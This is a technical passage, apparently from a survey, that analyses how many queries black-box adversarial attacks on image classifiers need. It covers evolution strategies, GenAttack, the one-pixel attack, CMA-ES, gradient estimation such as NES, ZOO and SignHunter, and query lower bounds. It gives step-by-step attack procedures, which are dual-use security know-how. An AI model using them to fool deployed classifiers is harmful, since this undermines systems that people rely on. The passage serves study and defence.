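An optimiser converges linearly if, on average, each evaluation multiplies the distance to the optimum by the same factor below 1. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES* that this factor is no better than $\exp(-1/d)$ for the (1+1) strategy in $d > 3$ dimensions. Their theorem covers functions whose curvature near the optimum stays between two positive limits, and increasing transformations of such functions.

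The proof uses an earlier lemma by Youhei Akimoto and colleagues, which holds for any objective. Even if a strategy were given the optimum's location and kept exactly those candidates that came closer to it, the expected decrease in the logarithm of the distance would be at most $1/d$ per evaluation, whatever the step size.

To cut the distance tenfold, the logarithm has to fall by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which takes at least $2.3d$ evaluations on average.

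| Evaluations for a tenfold reduction in distance | $d = 3{,}072$ | $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proved minimum, $1/d$ per evaluation | 7,100 | 347,000 |
| Ideal step size throughout, about $0.2/d$ | 35,000 | 1.7 million |
| Measured rate, about $0.1/d$ | 71,000 | 3.5 million |

Morinaga and colleagues measured this rate for the 2022 paper in experiments on quadratic functions with equal curvature in every direction. The experiments went up to 10,000 dimensions, so the figure of 3.5 million is an extrapolation. By that estimate, a real run needs about ten times the proved minimum, partly because most candidates fail and partly because the strategy has to find its step size by trial and error.

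The strategy is also not much slower than $1/d$ on such functions. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of a convex quadratic, with smallest eigenvalue $c_{\min}$, largest eigenvalue $c_{\max}$ and trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both papers guarantee that the logarithm of the distance falls by at least a constant times $c_{\min}/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ per evaluation when $d$ is large. If all curvatures are equal, this ratio is $1/d$, so the guarantee and the limit have the same order. (The large-$d$ formula in the 2022 paper assumes a target success rate between about 0.21 and 0.5, which narrowly excludes the usual one in five. The experiments used one in five and found the same scaling.)

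For gradient descent, the number of steps depends on the condition number $\kappa = c_{\max}/c_{\min}$, not on $d$. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$. If $\kappa = 1$, one step reaches the optimum. If $\kappa = 100$, reducing the distance tenfold takes at most 116 steps, whether the input has 3 values or 150,528. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

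Uneven curvature can slow the evolution strategy too, but the effect depends on how many directions are steep. Take $d = 3{,}072$ and $\kappa = 100$:

- If one direction has curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 1, the trace is 3,171. The measured rate implies about 73,000 evaluations for a tenfold reduction, hardly more than with equal curvature.
- If one direction has curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 100, the trace is 307,101. The measured rates, which lay between 0.1 and 2 times $c_{\min}/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, imply between 350,000 and 7 million evaluations.

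Gradient descent takes at most 116 steps in both cases, but it needs a suitable step size, and the best one depends on curvatures that an attacker seldom knows. The evolution strategy adjusts its own step size without knowing the curvatures. Morinaga and colleagues count this among its advantages over other derivative-free methods.

A neural network's loss is not quadratic and can have many local optima. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) extends the theory to such functions. The strategy in that paper samples several candidates and moves to a weighted average of the best. If it starts close enough to a smooth local minimum with small enough steps, with high probability it converges at the same rate as on the quadratic that approximates $f$ there.

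Even this result doesn't carry over directly to attacks, because it assumes that the gradient is zero at the minimum, and an attacker usually reaches the limit of the perturbation budget first. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) reports that most of the adversarial examples its evolutionary attack found lay on the edge of the allowed ball. The convergence rates are therefore a better guide to how the number of queries grows with $d$ than to how many queries a particular attack needs.

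### One bit per comparison

The dependence on $d$ also follows from counting information. A comparison between two candidates has two possible results, so it gives the attacker at most one bit. Picking the best of $\lambda$ candidates has $\lambda$ possible results, so it gives at most $\log_2 \lambda$ bits. One backward pass computes all $d$ components of the gradient, and for a CIFAR-10 image their signs alone amount to 3,072 bits.

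Suppose the optimum could be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and the attacker wants to come within $R/10$ of it. The ball has $10^d$ times the volume of one with radius $R/10$, so the attacker must distinguish at least $10^d$ regions. This takes $d \log_2 10 \approx 3.3d$ bits, or about 10,200 for $d = 3{,}072$ and 500,000 for $d = 150{,}528$. At one bit per query, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee success with fewer queries than this.

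This minimum is somewhat higher than the 7,100 and 347,000 in the table because it applies to an attacker who doesn't know where the optimum is, whereas the lemma behind the table allows for a strategy that can recognise every improvement in distance. Earlier work had shown that some widely used evolution strategies converge at best linearly, with a convergence factor that quickly approaches 1 as the dimension grows. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) extends limits of this kind to a very wide class of strategies.

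A comparison gives a full bit of information only if both results are equally likely. When one candidate in five succeeds, a comparison gives 0.72 bits on average. When one in 360 succeeds, it gives about 0.03 bits, because the attacker could have predicted the failure. Longer steps succeed less often, so an attacker who takes them to save queries gets much less information from each query.

A score-based query returns more than one bit, but the (1+1) strategy discards most of that information. Methods that use the score values themselves, including those that estimate gradients, are not subject to the one-bit limit, so their lower bounds need a different argument.

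### GenAttack, step by step

GenAttack, the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues designed for targeted attacks, has a population of only six candidates. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Initialise. Make six copies of the original image and add uniform random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every value of each copy.
2. Score. Query the model on every candidate and compute its fitness, $\ln p_t - \ln \sum_{k \ne t} p_k$, where $t$ is the target label. The fitness is zero when the target has half the probability and negative below that.
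3. Check. If the model gives the fittest candidate the target label, stop. Otherwise, copy this candidate unchanged into the next generation, so that the best score never falls.
4. Select. For each of the five remaining places, draw two parents at random, with a higher chance for fitter candidates. A softmax over the fitness values sets the chances.
5. Cross over. Build a child by taking each input value from one parent or the other.
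6. Mutate. With a probability of 5% for each value, add random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, then clip the child to the budget. On average, this changes about 154 of the 3,072 values.
7. Return to step 2 with the new population.

The paper's crossover formula weights each parent by its share of the pair's combined fitness. Taken literally, this would favour the weaker parent whenever both fitness values are negative, as they are for most of a run. For example, parents with fitness $-1$ and $-3$ would get weights of 25% and 75%. The formula was presumably meant to use the selection probabilities from step 4.

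Unlike the (1+1) strategy, GenAttack uses the size of the fitness values to choose parents, so the one-bit limit doesn't strictly apply. But it still generates changes at random, without identifying which input values made a candidate fitter. A child may inherit a harmful change along with a useful one, and only later generations can separate them.

Alzantot and colleagues counted the median number of queries in successful attacks towards random target labels:

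| Dataset and version | $\varepsilon$ | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, basic version | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 |
| ImageNet, improved version | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |

The improved version searches for a perturbation on a coarser grid of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarges it to the image's 299 by 299 pixels. It also reduces the rate and size of mutations when progress stalls. The coarser grid has 9.7 times fewer values, and the median number of queries fell by a factor of 8.8. This is close to the drop expected if the number of queries were proportional to $d$, although the experiment also changed the mutation schedule.

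These results were striking in 2018, since ZOO needed more than two million queries on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the gap is due more to ZOO's slow method of estimating the gradient one input value at a time than to any advantage of evolution. A gradient-estimating attack from the same year, based on natural evolution strategies, needed a median of 14,737 queries on the same ImageNet model, only a third more than GenAttack.

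### Why an attack can stop early

GenAttack's median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 is far below the 7,100 evaluations in the table of convergence rates. But an attacker can stop as soon as the model gives the wrong answer, which doesn't require getting close to an optimum.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker starts by changing every input value by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign. Each query flips one randomly chosen sign, and the attacker keeps the flip if the loss rises. The attacker corrects a wrong sign the first time they pick it and never reverses it afterwards. After $q$ queries, the expected share of the gradient step's gain is therefore about

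$$1 - e^{-q/d} .$$

For $d = 3{,}072$, the attacker gets a fifth of the gain after about 690 queries, half after 2,100 and 90% after 7,100. FGSM would get all of it from one backward pass. A fifth of the gain was enough to fool a classifier on most images in the ImageNet experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, so an attack on a fragile model can succeed long before the search converges. The number of queries needed for a given share of the gain is still proportional to $d$, so a fifth of the gain would take about 34,000 queries on an image with 150,528 values.

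### Differential evolution on a single pixel

An attacker can also choose a problem with far fewer dimensions. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) did this in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* by changing only one pixel, by any amount. Each candidate is then five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

They used differential evolution with a population of 400 candidates. To make a new candidate, the algorithm picks three existing ones at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. (The paper prints a plus sign where the usual formula has a minus.) Each new candidate competes with one existing candidate, and the fitter one survives. While the population is spread out, the differences are large and the algorithm explores widely. As the population gathers around good pixels, the differences shrink, so the steps get smaller without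 a separate rule for step size.

One run lasts at most 100 generations and can take about 40,000 queries. Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 23% to 35% of the original CIFAR-10 test images. The rate was 64% to 73% on a modified version of the dataset, whose images already contained distortions. For the modified version, Su and colleagues counted an image as fooled if any of nine targeted runs succeeded, so a single image could take about 360,000 queries. The attack also changed the label that AlexNet, an older network, assigned to 16% of ImageNet test images.

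Evolutionary search suits this problem because 400 candidates cover a five-dimensional space reasonably well. A gradient is also less informative here than usual, since it describes the effect of small changes, while the attack may turn a black pixel white. Evolutionary search has neither advantage when an attack makes a small change to every pixel.

### What populations and learned covariance change

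A population-based attack takes less time if each generation can run as one batch, but batching doesn't reduce the number of queries. Lapid and colleagues used 70 candidates and up to 600 generations on CIFAR-10, which amounts to as many as 600 sequential batches and 42,000 queries.

Whether a population also saves queries depends on how much of the ranking the algorithm uses. If it uses the full order of $\lambda$ candidates, there are $\lambda!$ possible results, compared with $\lambda$ if it uses only the best candidate.

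| Candidates per generation | Bits per query, best candidate only | Bits per query, full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 7.2 |

An algorithm that uses only the best candidate gains less from each query as the population grows. Alzantot and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied GenAttack's population size on 20 images. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries, so they chose a population of six.

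The figures for full rankings are upper limits, and simple objectives cannot produce every possible order. Even if every ranking supplied the maximum information, a search with 25 candidates per generation would need about 3,000 queries to collect the 10,200 bits for a tenfold reduction at $d = 3{,}072$. The number of bits required grows in proportion to $d$.

Recombination uses more of the ranking by averaging several of the best candidates. Each candidate's step has a small component in the useful direction, and these components tend to point the same way because selection favoured them. The sideways components are mostly random, so averaging five steps shrinks them by a factor of about 2.2. The attacker can then take a longer step without losing the improvement, but must evaluate the whole generation to find that step.

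The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws each generation of candidates from a normal distribution with a mean, a step size and a covariance matrix, which determines how far the samples spread in each direction. After ranking the candidates, it moves the mean towards the best ones and stretches the distribution along directions in which recent steps succeeded. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples (2019)* explains that CMA-ES thereby learns a second-order model of the objective from rankings alone, without derivatives or function values. According to *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms (2016)*, it comes close to the upper limit on information use for comparison-based methods that don't reuse earlier generations.

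Learning the covariance helps with uneven curvature. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix (2026)* describes how the covariance becomes proportional to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives after a settling period. CMA-ES then takes long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions, so it searches as if all curvatures were equal. In the earlier example with one flat direction and 3,071 steep ones, this would remove the roughly hundredfold slowdown. CMA-ES would still have to search $d$ equally curved directions, which is the source of the $1/d$ rate.

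The covariance matrix in CMA-ES has about 4.7 million distinct entries for $d = 3{,}072$ and 11.3 billion for $d = 150{,}528$. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack (2019)* calls CMA-ES "catastrophically slow in high dimension" because it has to compute the square root of this matrix. Attackers therefore run CMA-ES on a coarse grid or a small tile.

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared the (1+1) strategy with CMA-ES on ImageNet classifiers in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*. Both searched a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, so $d$ was 3,072, and had at most 10,000 queries. The success rates on the network ResNet-50 were:

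| Attack | (1+1) strategy | CMA-ES, 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 71% | 99.9% |
| Untargeted, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 22% | 84% |
| Targeted | 6% | 77% |

With the larger budget, the (1+1) strategy mostly succeeded early or not at all. Its successful attacks took 89 queries on average, but it failed on 29% of the images after all 10,000 queries. The search started from normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, clipped to $\pm 0.05$, so about 96% of the values began at the limit. Many of the successes therefore came from random patterns at nearly full strength, as Qiu and colleagues noted. The targeted attack needed a real search, and at a rate of $0.1/d$, 10,000 evaluations reduce the distance to an optimum by only 28%.

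CMA-ES did much better, but probably not because of its covariance matrix. Ranking 25 candidates in each of 400 generations gives at most about 33,000 bits, far too few to learn the matrix's 4.7 million entries. Recombination and better step-size control are more likely explanations. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the population helped CMA-ES explore, but they did not test the algorithm's components separately.

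## What does it cost to estimate the gradient from outputs alone?

The (1+1) strategy uses only whether a change helped. A score-based attacker also sees how much the loss changed, so they can measure its slope in any direction they try. They can then build an approximate gradient from these slopes.

### One input value at a time

The simplest approach measures each component of the gradient separately. Let $e_i$ be the direction that changes input value $i$ alone, and let $\mu$ be a small distance. The attacker can use a forward difference or a central difference:

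$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + \mu e_i) - L(x)}{\mu} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat g_i = \frac{L(x + \mu e_i) - L(x - \mu e_i)}{2\mu} .$$

Estimating the full gradient takes $d + 1$ queries with forward differences, which reuse the query at $x$ for every coordinate, and $2d$ with central differences. Central differences are more accurate because curvature changes both losses by nearly the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of its effect.

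ZOO updates randomly chosen input values without waiting for a full gradient. It estimates the derivative for each value with a central difference, which takes two queries. If the attacker also knows the loss at the current point, the same two queries give an estimate of the second derivative with respect to that value, $(L(x + \mu e_i) - 2L(x) + L(x - \mu e_i))/\mu^2$. One version of ZOO uses this to set the step size.

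The distance $\mu$ can be too small as well as too large. Suppose the model's reported loss is accurate to within $\nu$, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove that the error of the forward-difference gradient is then at most

$$\sqrt{d}\left( \frac{\beta\mu}{2} + \frac{2\nu}{\mu} \right) .$$

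The first term comes from curvature and grows with $\mu$, while the second comes from inaccurate outputs and shrinks as $\mu$ grows. The bound is smallest at $\mu = 2\sqrt{\nu/\beta}$, where it still allows an error of $2\sqrt{d\beta\nu}$. When the true gradient is not much longer than that, the estimate may point in any direction and the attack can stall.

Rounding alone can cause this. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the correct class had a probability of 0.9 and every gradient entry had size 0.02. Changing one input value by 0.01 moves that probability by about 0.00018, so a service that rounds its scores to three decimal places would usually hide the change.

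### Random directions and NES

An attacker can instead measure slopes along random directions that change every input value at once. The random-direction estimator given earlier does this with $q + 1$ queries.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) arrive at almost the same formula from a different starting point. Instead of improving a single candidate $x$, NES improves a cloud of candidates, normally distributed around $x$ with standard deviation $\mu$, and maximises their average loss. Roith and colleagues set out the derivation. The gradient of this average with respect to the centre of the cloud is itself an average of losses times directions, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

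$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{q} L(x + \mu u_i)\, u_i , \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) .$$

Estimating the gradient this way takes $q$ queries. The "natural" in natural evolution strategies (NES) refers to the natural gradient, which adjusts a step for the shape of the distribution. If the distribution has a fixed, round shape, the adjustment only rescales the step, and the original NES attack omits it.

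The formula is too noisy to use as it stands. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.105, so with $\mu = 0.001$ every direction gets a weight of about 105 whether it helps or not. In the CIFAR-10 example, the slopes change these weights by only about 1.1 in either direction. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. Subtracting $L(x)$ from each loss solves the problem without changing the expected estimate, because the random directions average to zero. NES attacks usually query opposite pairs instead, which takes $2q$ queries:

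$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \big[ L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x - \mu u_i) \big]\, u_i .$$

### How close is the estimate to the true gradient?

Suppose the attacker measures exact slopes along $q$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_q$ that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The slope along $v_i$ is $g \cdot v_i$, and the estimate is

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (g \cdot v_i)\, v_i .$$

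This is the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the chosen directions. Its dot product with $g$ equals its own squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the two is $\|\hat g\|_2 / \|g\|_2$, and

$$\cos^2 = \frac{\sum_i (g \cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2} .$$

Each term in the sum averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$, by the symmetry argument used earlier for a single random direction, so the expected squared cosine is exactly $q/d$. The same holds if the attacker measures the derivatives with respect to $q$ randomly chosen input values, as ZOO does.

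| | CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$ | ImageNet, $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine, 1 direction | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Typical cosine, 50 directions | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| Typical cosine, 1,000 directions | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Directions for a cosine of 0.5 | 768 | 37,632 |
| Directions for a cosine of 0.9 | 2,488 | 121,928 |

A gradient estimate from 50 directions on an ImageNet image is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. It is about as good as a single random direction with the correct sign on CIFAR-10.

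Even so, a poor estimate may be enough. When the loss is nearly linear, the gain from an $L_2$ step along the estimate equals the gain from an equally long step along the gradient, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine grows with the square root of $q$, so the first few directions contribute the most. An $L_\infty$ attack uses the signs of the estimate. If all gradient entries have the same size, 60% of the signs are right once $q$ reaches about $0.06d$, which is 185 directions for CIFAR-10 and about 9,100 for ImageNet. The step then achieves a fifth of the gain from the true signs, which was enough for most images in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

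### Larger batches save iterations but not queries

When curvature rather than the perturbation budget limits the step, the progress depends on the squared cosine. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, a step $\alpha \hat g$ raises the loss by at least

$$\alpha\, g \cdot \hat g - \frac{\beta}{2}\, \alpha^2 \|\hat g\|_2^2 .$$

For perpendicular directions, $g \cdot \hat g = \|\hat g\|_2^2$, and the best choice is $\alpha = 1/\beta$. The guaranteed gain is then $\|\hat g\|_2^2/(2\beta)$, which averages

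$$\frac{q}{d} \cdot \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2\beta} .$$

The second factor is the guaranteed gain from a true gradient step. Dividing by $q$ shows that each measured slope contributes $1/d$ of that gain, however many slopes the attacker collects before moving. To match one true gradient step on an ImageNet image, the attacker needs about 150,500 slopes, whether they measure one direction in each of 150,500 iterations or 50 directions in each of about 3,000.

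Forward differences need one query per slope, plus one per iteration for the current loss. That extra query is half the total when $q = 1$ and 2% when $q = 50$. Opposite pairs need two queries per slope at any batch size.

Independent Gaussian directions do worse than perpendicular ones in large batches because they overlap. An identity in the paper by Berahas and colleagues implies that the estimate's squared length averages $1 + (d+1)/q$ times that of the true gradient. With the best step size, the expected guaranteed gain is $q/(q + d + 1)$ times that of a true gradient step. This is about half at $q = d$, whereas $d$ perpendicular directions recover the whole gradient. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) proves that, for plain averaging under a fixed query budget, using more than one query per iteration always hurts. The loss is tiny when $q$ is far below $d$,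 and an attacker who can run queries in parallel may accept it to finish sooner.

With a single Gaussian direction, the best step is also about $d$ times shorter than with the true gradient. Berahas and colleagues similarly point out that methods using only two evaluations per iteration need about $d$ times as many iterations as methods with accurate gradients.

Estimating a gradient therefore doesn't remove the dependence on $d$ that slows evolutionary search, but it does improve the constant. Take the quadratic with equal curvature from the previous section, with $d = 3{,}072$ and a known curvature. Batches of 50 perpendicular directions reduce the distance to the optimum tenfold in about 14,300 queries, compared with 35,000 for the (1+1) strategy with ideal step sizes. (A full set of 3,072 directions would reach this optimum in one step, as the true gradient does.)

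### Finite differences, interpolation and Gaussian smoothing

Berahas and colleagues compared estimators by how many directions they need for an accurate gradient, meaning one with $\|\hat g - g\|_2 \le \theta \|g\|_2$ for a chosen $\theta$ below 1. Forward differences and linear interpolation both need $d$ directions. Linear interpolation fits a linear function to the losses at $d$ points around $x$, which can lie in any linearly independent directions. The attacker finds the gradient by solving a system of $d$ equations.

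Interpolation lets an attacker keep old points and replace only a few per iteration, whereas finite differences need a new set each time. However, the directions must not be close to parallel, because this magnifies errors, and solving the equations generally takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, or about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for an ImageNet image. Perpendicular directions avoid both problems.

Gaussian smoothing, the random-direction method behind NES, has much worse bounds. For $\theta = 0.5$, $d = 3{,}072$ and a 90% chance of success, the bounds in the 2021 paper require about 4.4 million Gaussian directions, or 3.2 million random directions of length 1. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019) gave an earlier figure of $2d/(\theta^2\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of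 failure, which is about 246,000 directions here.

These guarantees are far from tight. On a linear loss, the squared relative error of Gaussian averaging is $(d+1)/q$ on average, so about 12,300 directions are enough to reduce the typical relative error to one half. This is still four times as many as forward differences need to recover the gradient exactly.

The 2021 paper concludes that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage in standard optimisation methods such as line search, which tries several step lengths along each estimated gradient. But an attacker can seldom make $d$ queries per step, and with few directions the difference between random and perpendicular ones nearly disappears, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. With 50 directions on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed gain as a share of a true gradient step's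 gain is 1.63% for perpendicular directions and 1.60% for Gaussian ones.

### Estimating only the signs

Since an $L_\infty$ step needs only the signs of the gradient, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly asked whether an attacker could find them without estimating the sizes. They were encouraged by an older result that finding all the signs would take at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries, or 265 for CIFAR-10, if the attacker learned from each query how many signs in a guess were correct. An attacker can work out this number from the loss only if the loss is linear and all gradient entries have the same size, which a real attacker can't count on.

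Their algorithm, SignHunter, works on progressively smaller blocks:

1. Start with a random vector $s$ of plus and minus signs, and query the model at $x + \mu s$.
2. Flip all the signs, query again, and undo the flip if the loss is lower.
3. Do the same for the first half of the signs, then the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single signs.

The complete procedure takes $2^{\lceil \log_2 d + 1 \rceil}$ queries, which is between $2d$ and $4d$. That is 8,192 for CIFAR-10 and 524,288 for ImageNet. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that the resulting attack is at least as effective as FGSM, provided the differences in loss accurately reflect the slopes. They acknowledge that flipping one sign at a time would find all the signs in only $d + 1$ queries, but flipping them in blocks helps an attacker who stops early.

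If the loss is linear and its gradient entries are equal in size, the numbers of right and wrong signs in a block of $m$ random signs typically differ by about $0.8\sqrt{m}$. The flip test ensures that the right signs are the majority. Testing every block takes about $2d/m$ queries and achieves about $0.8/\sqrt{m}$ of the gradient step's gain, which is a fifth for blocks of 16.

| Queries for a fifth of the gain | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
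|---|---|---|
| Flipping single signs at random | 690 | 34,000 |
| SignHunter | about 400 | about 19,000 |
| One gradient estimate, perpendicular directions | about 190 | about 9,100 |

The gradient estimate needs the fewest queries because it uses the size of each change in loss, while SignHunter uses only whether the loss rose. The gradient estimate also assumes exact slopes, which rounding can make inaccurate.

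Real images don't fit this model. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter fooled a standard MNIST classifier with 12 queries on average. In 12 queries, it can't test any block smaller than an eighth of the image, and in the random model, blocks that large would yield less than a tenth of the gain. Either the classifier was very fragile, or the gradient signs of nearby pixels agreed much more often than they would by chance.

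### Some evolutionary methods follow a gradient

Roith and colleagues show that consensus hopping, like NES, moves along an estimated gradient, although its formula contains no slopes at all. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw candidates $x_n = c + \mu \xi_n$ around the current centre $c$, where $\xi_n$ is standard normal noise.
2. Query the model and give each candidate the weight $e^{\gamma L(x_n)}$.
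3. Move the centre to the weighted average of the candidates.

The parameter $\gamma$ controls the strength of selection. If it is zero, all candidates count equally, and if it is very large, the centre moves to the best one.

When the noise is small, the weight of a candidate is, to first order, proportional to $1 + \gamma\mu\, g \cdot \xi_n$, so candidates further along the gradient get more weight. The centre moves by the weighted average of the displacements $\mu \xi_n$. With many samples, the unweighted average of $\xi_n$ approaches zero and the average of $(g \cdot \xi_n)\,\xi_n$ approaches $g$. The centre therefore moves by about $\gamma\mu^2 g$, which is a gradient step of size $\alpha = \gamma\mu^2$.

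Roith and colleagues formalise this argument. If the gradient changes at a limited rate, then with infinitely many samples and suitably scaled noise, NES moves by $\alpha g$ plus an error of order $\alpha^{3/2}$. Consensus hopping does the same if the gradient is also bounded. The error shrinks faster than the step, and with suitably decreasing step sizes the iterates reach points where the gradient is arbitrarily close to zero.

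If the noise is not small, each method follows the gradient of its own smoothed loss. For NES this is the average loss over the cloud, and for consensus hopping it is a version that counts high-loss points more heavily:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \mu\xi)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L(x + \mu\xi)}\big] .$$

Smoothing can remove small local maxima that would trap an attacker using the exact gradient. For example, averaging over the cloud reduces a sine-shaped ripple in the loss with a wavelength of $2\mu$ to 0.7% of its original height.

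The convergence proof does not cover a finite number of samples. Roith and colleagues leave that case open because it would require good bounds on the variance of the estimates. They use 50 samples per iteration in most of their tests, and 50 directions on CIFAR-10 give a typical cosine of only 0.13. The proposition also does not apply to methods that select individual survivors, such as GenAttack.

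### Reusing earlier queries

The calculations so far assume that the attacker discards all measurements after each step. But the gradient usually changes little between neighbouring steps, so recent measurements can still help estimate it. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ZoAR that reuses them. It keeps the directions and losses from the last few iterations and computes each new estimate from all of them. It also subtracts the average of the stored losses from each loss, instead of the loss at the current point, which reduces the variance of the estimate and saves one query per iteration.

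The test of ZoAR used a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, with two new queries per iteration and a memory of six iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations before the first success, over five runs with each of two rules for updating the image.

| Estimator | ZO-AdaMM | R-AdaZO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random directions | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Averaged baseline, no reuse | 3,260 | 1,240 |
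| ZoAR | 1,100 | 856 |
| Speed-up of ZoAR over plain | 5.92 | 2.72 |

Reuse accounts for a factor of about 3.0 in the speed-up under the first rule and 1.4 under the second, and the new baseline accounts for the rest. The plain estimator also needs the loss at the current point, so it uses three queries per iteration, while ZoAR uses two. The larger speed-up would be nearly ninefold if measured in queries rather than iterations.

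Reusing old measurements also biases the estimate. Its expected value is the average of the smoothed gradients at the last six points, not the gradient at the current one, so keeping measurements from many past points or taking large steps can mislead the attacker.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with ZoVH, which also uses the same stored queries to estimate curvature. In ten runs on another MNIST network, the plain method needed 1,629 iterations on average, ZoAR 538 and ZoVH 403, a 4.04-fold speed-up over the plain method. According to the paper's analysis, reuse helps by reducing the constants in the convergence bound, but it does not change how the number of iterations grows as the attacker demands a smaller gradient. Neither paper tests an attack on images larger than MNIST's, which have only 784 input values.

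## Is the extra cost unavoidable in theory?

Every gradient-free method described so far requires a number of queries roughly proportional to $d$. A better algorithm might still exist, and only a proof covering all possible algorithms can rule that out.

To prove a query lower bound, a researcher fixes a class of functions, the information each query returns and a tolerance $\tau$, then shows that every algorithm of a given kind needs at least $N$ queries on some function in the class to get within $\tau$ of the optimum. Researchers call this field oracle complexity, where the oracle is whatever answers the queries. Only queries count, so the algorithm may do unlimited computation between them.

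Suppose an attacker has measured the slope of a linear loss along 3,000 perpendicular directions of a CIFAR-10 image and found zero each time. The gradient may still be large, and it may point either way along any of the other 72 directions. No single perturbation works for all these possibilities, so an algorithm that stops here must fail on some of them. Many lower bounds rest on this kind of argument, in which too few queries leave several functions that fit every answer but have different solutions.

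### Noisy values and comparisons

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) studies convex functions, on which every local minimum is a global one. An algorithm that receives gradients with random noise needs about $1/\tau^2$ steps. One that instead receives two function values with the same noise at each step needs about $d/\tau^2$. The paper proves that no algorithm given such pairs can improve on this by more than a constant factor, or a logarithmic one in some versions of the problem. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\tau = 0.1$, with the other constants set to 1, the algorithm needs about 100 steps with gradients and about 307,200 with function values.

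The proof uses linear functions with a hidden sign for each input value. Each sign that the algorithm gets wrong adds a fixed amount to its final error, so an algorithm that optimises well must have identified most of the signs. A pair of noisy function values carries too little information about the $d$ signs for the algorithm to identify them quickly. Evaluating the function more times per step reduces the number of steps but not the total number of evaluations, which agrees with the earlier result on batches.

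Duchi and colleagues point out that the gap disappears if computing each component of the gradient takes as much work as computing one function value. Backpropagation takes far less work per component.

The two values in each pair must share their noise. With only one noisy value per step, the general lower bound rises to about $d^2/\tau^2$. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied the case where every value has fresh noise, for functions that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. The error can be as small as about $1/N$ after $N$ noisy gradients, but is at least about $\sqrt{d/N}$ after $N$ noisy values. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10 times as many gradients, but 100 times as many values at the best possible rate.

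They proved a similar bound for comparisons. If noise makes a comparison less reliable as the two values get closer, as Gaussian noise does, the error is again at least about $\sqrt{d/N}$. Their comparison-only algorithm achieves this dependence on $N$ up to logarithmic factors, but with $d^3$ in place of $d$. So using only which value is larger has little effect on how fast the error falls with $N$.

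Comparisons are much more useful when they are right with a fixed probability above one half, however close the values are. The lower bound on the error then falls exponentially in $N/d$, so each tenfold reduction in error may take only a number of comparisons proportional to $d$. The (1+1) strategy achieves this scaling on simple quadratics.

### Exact values

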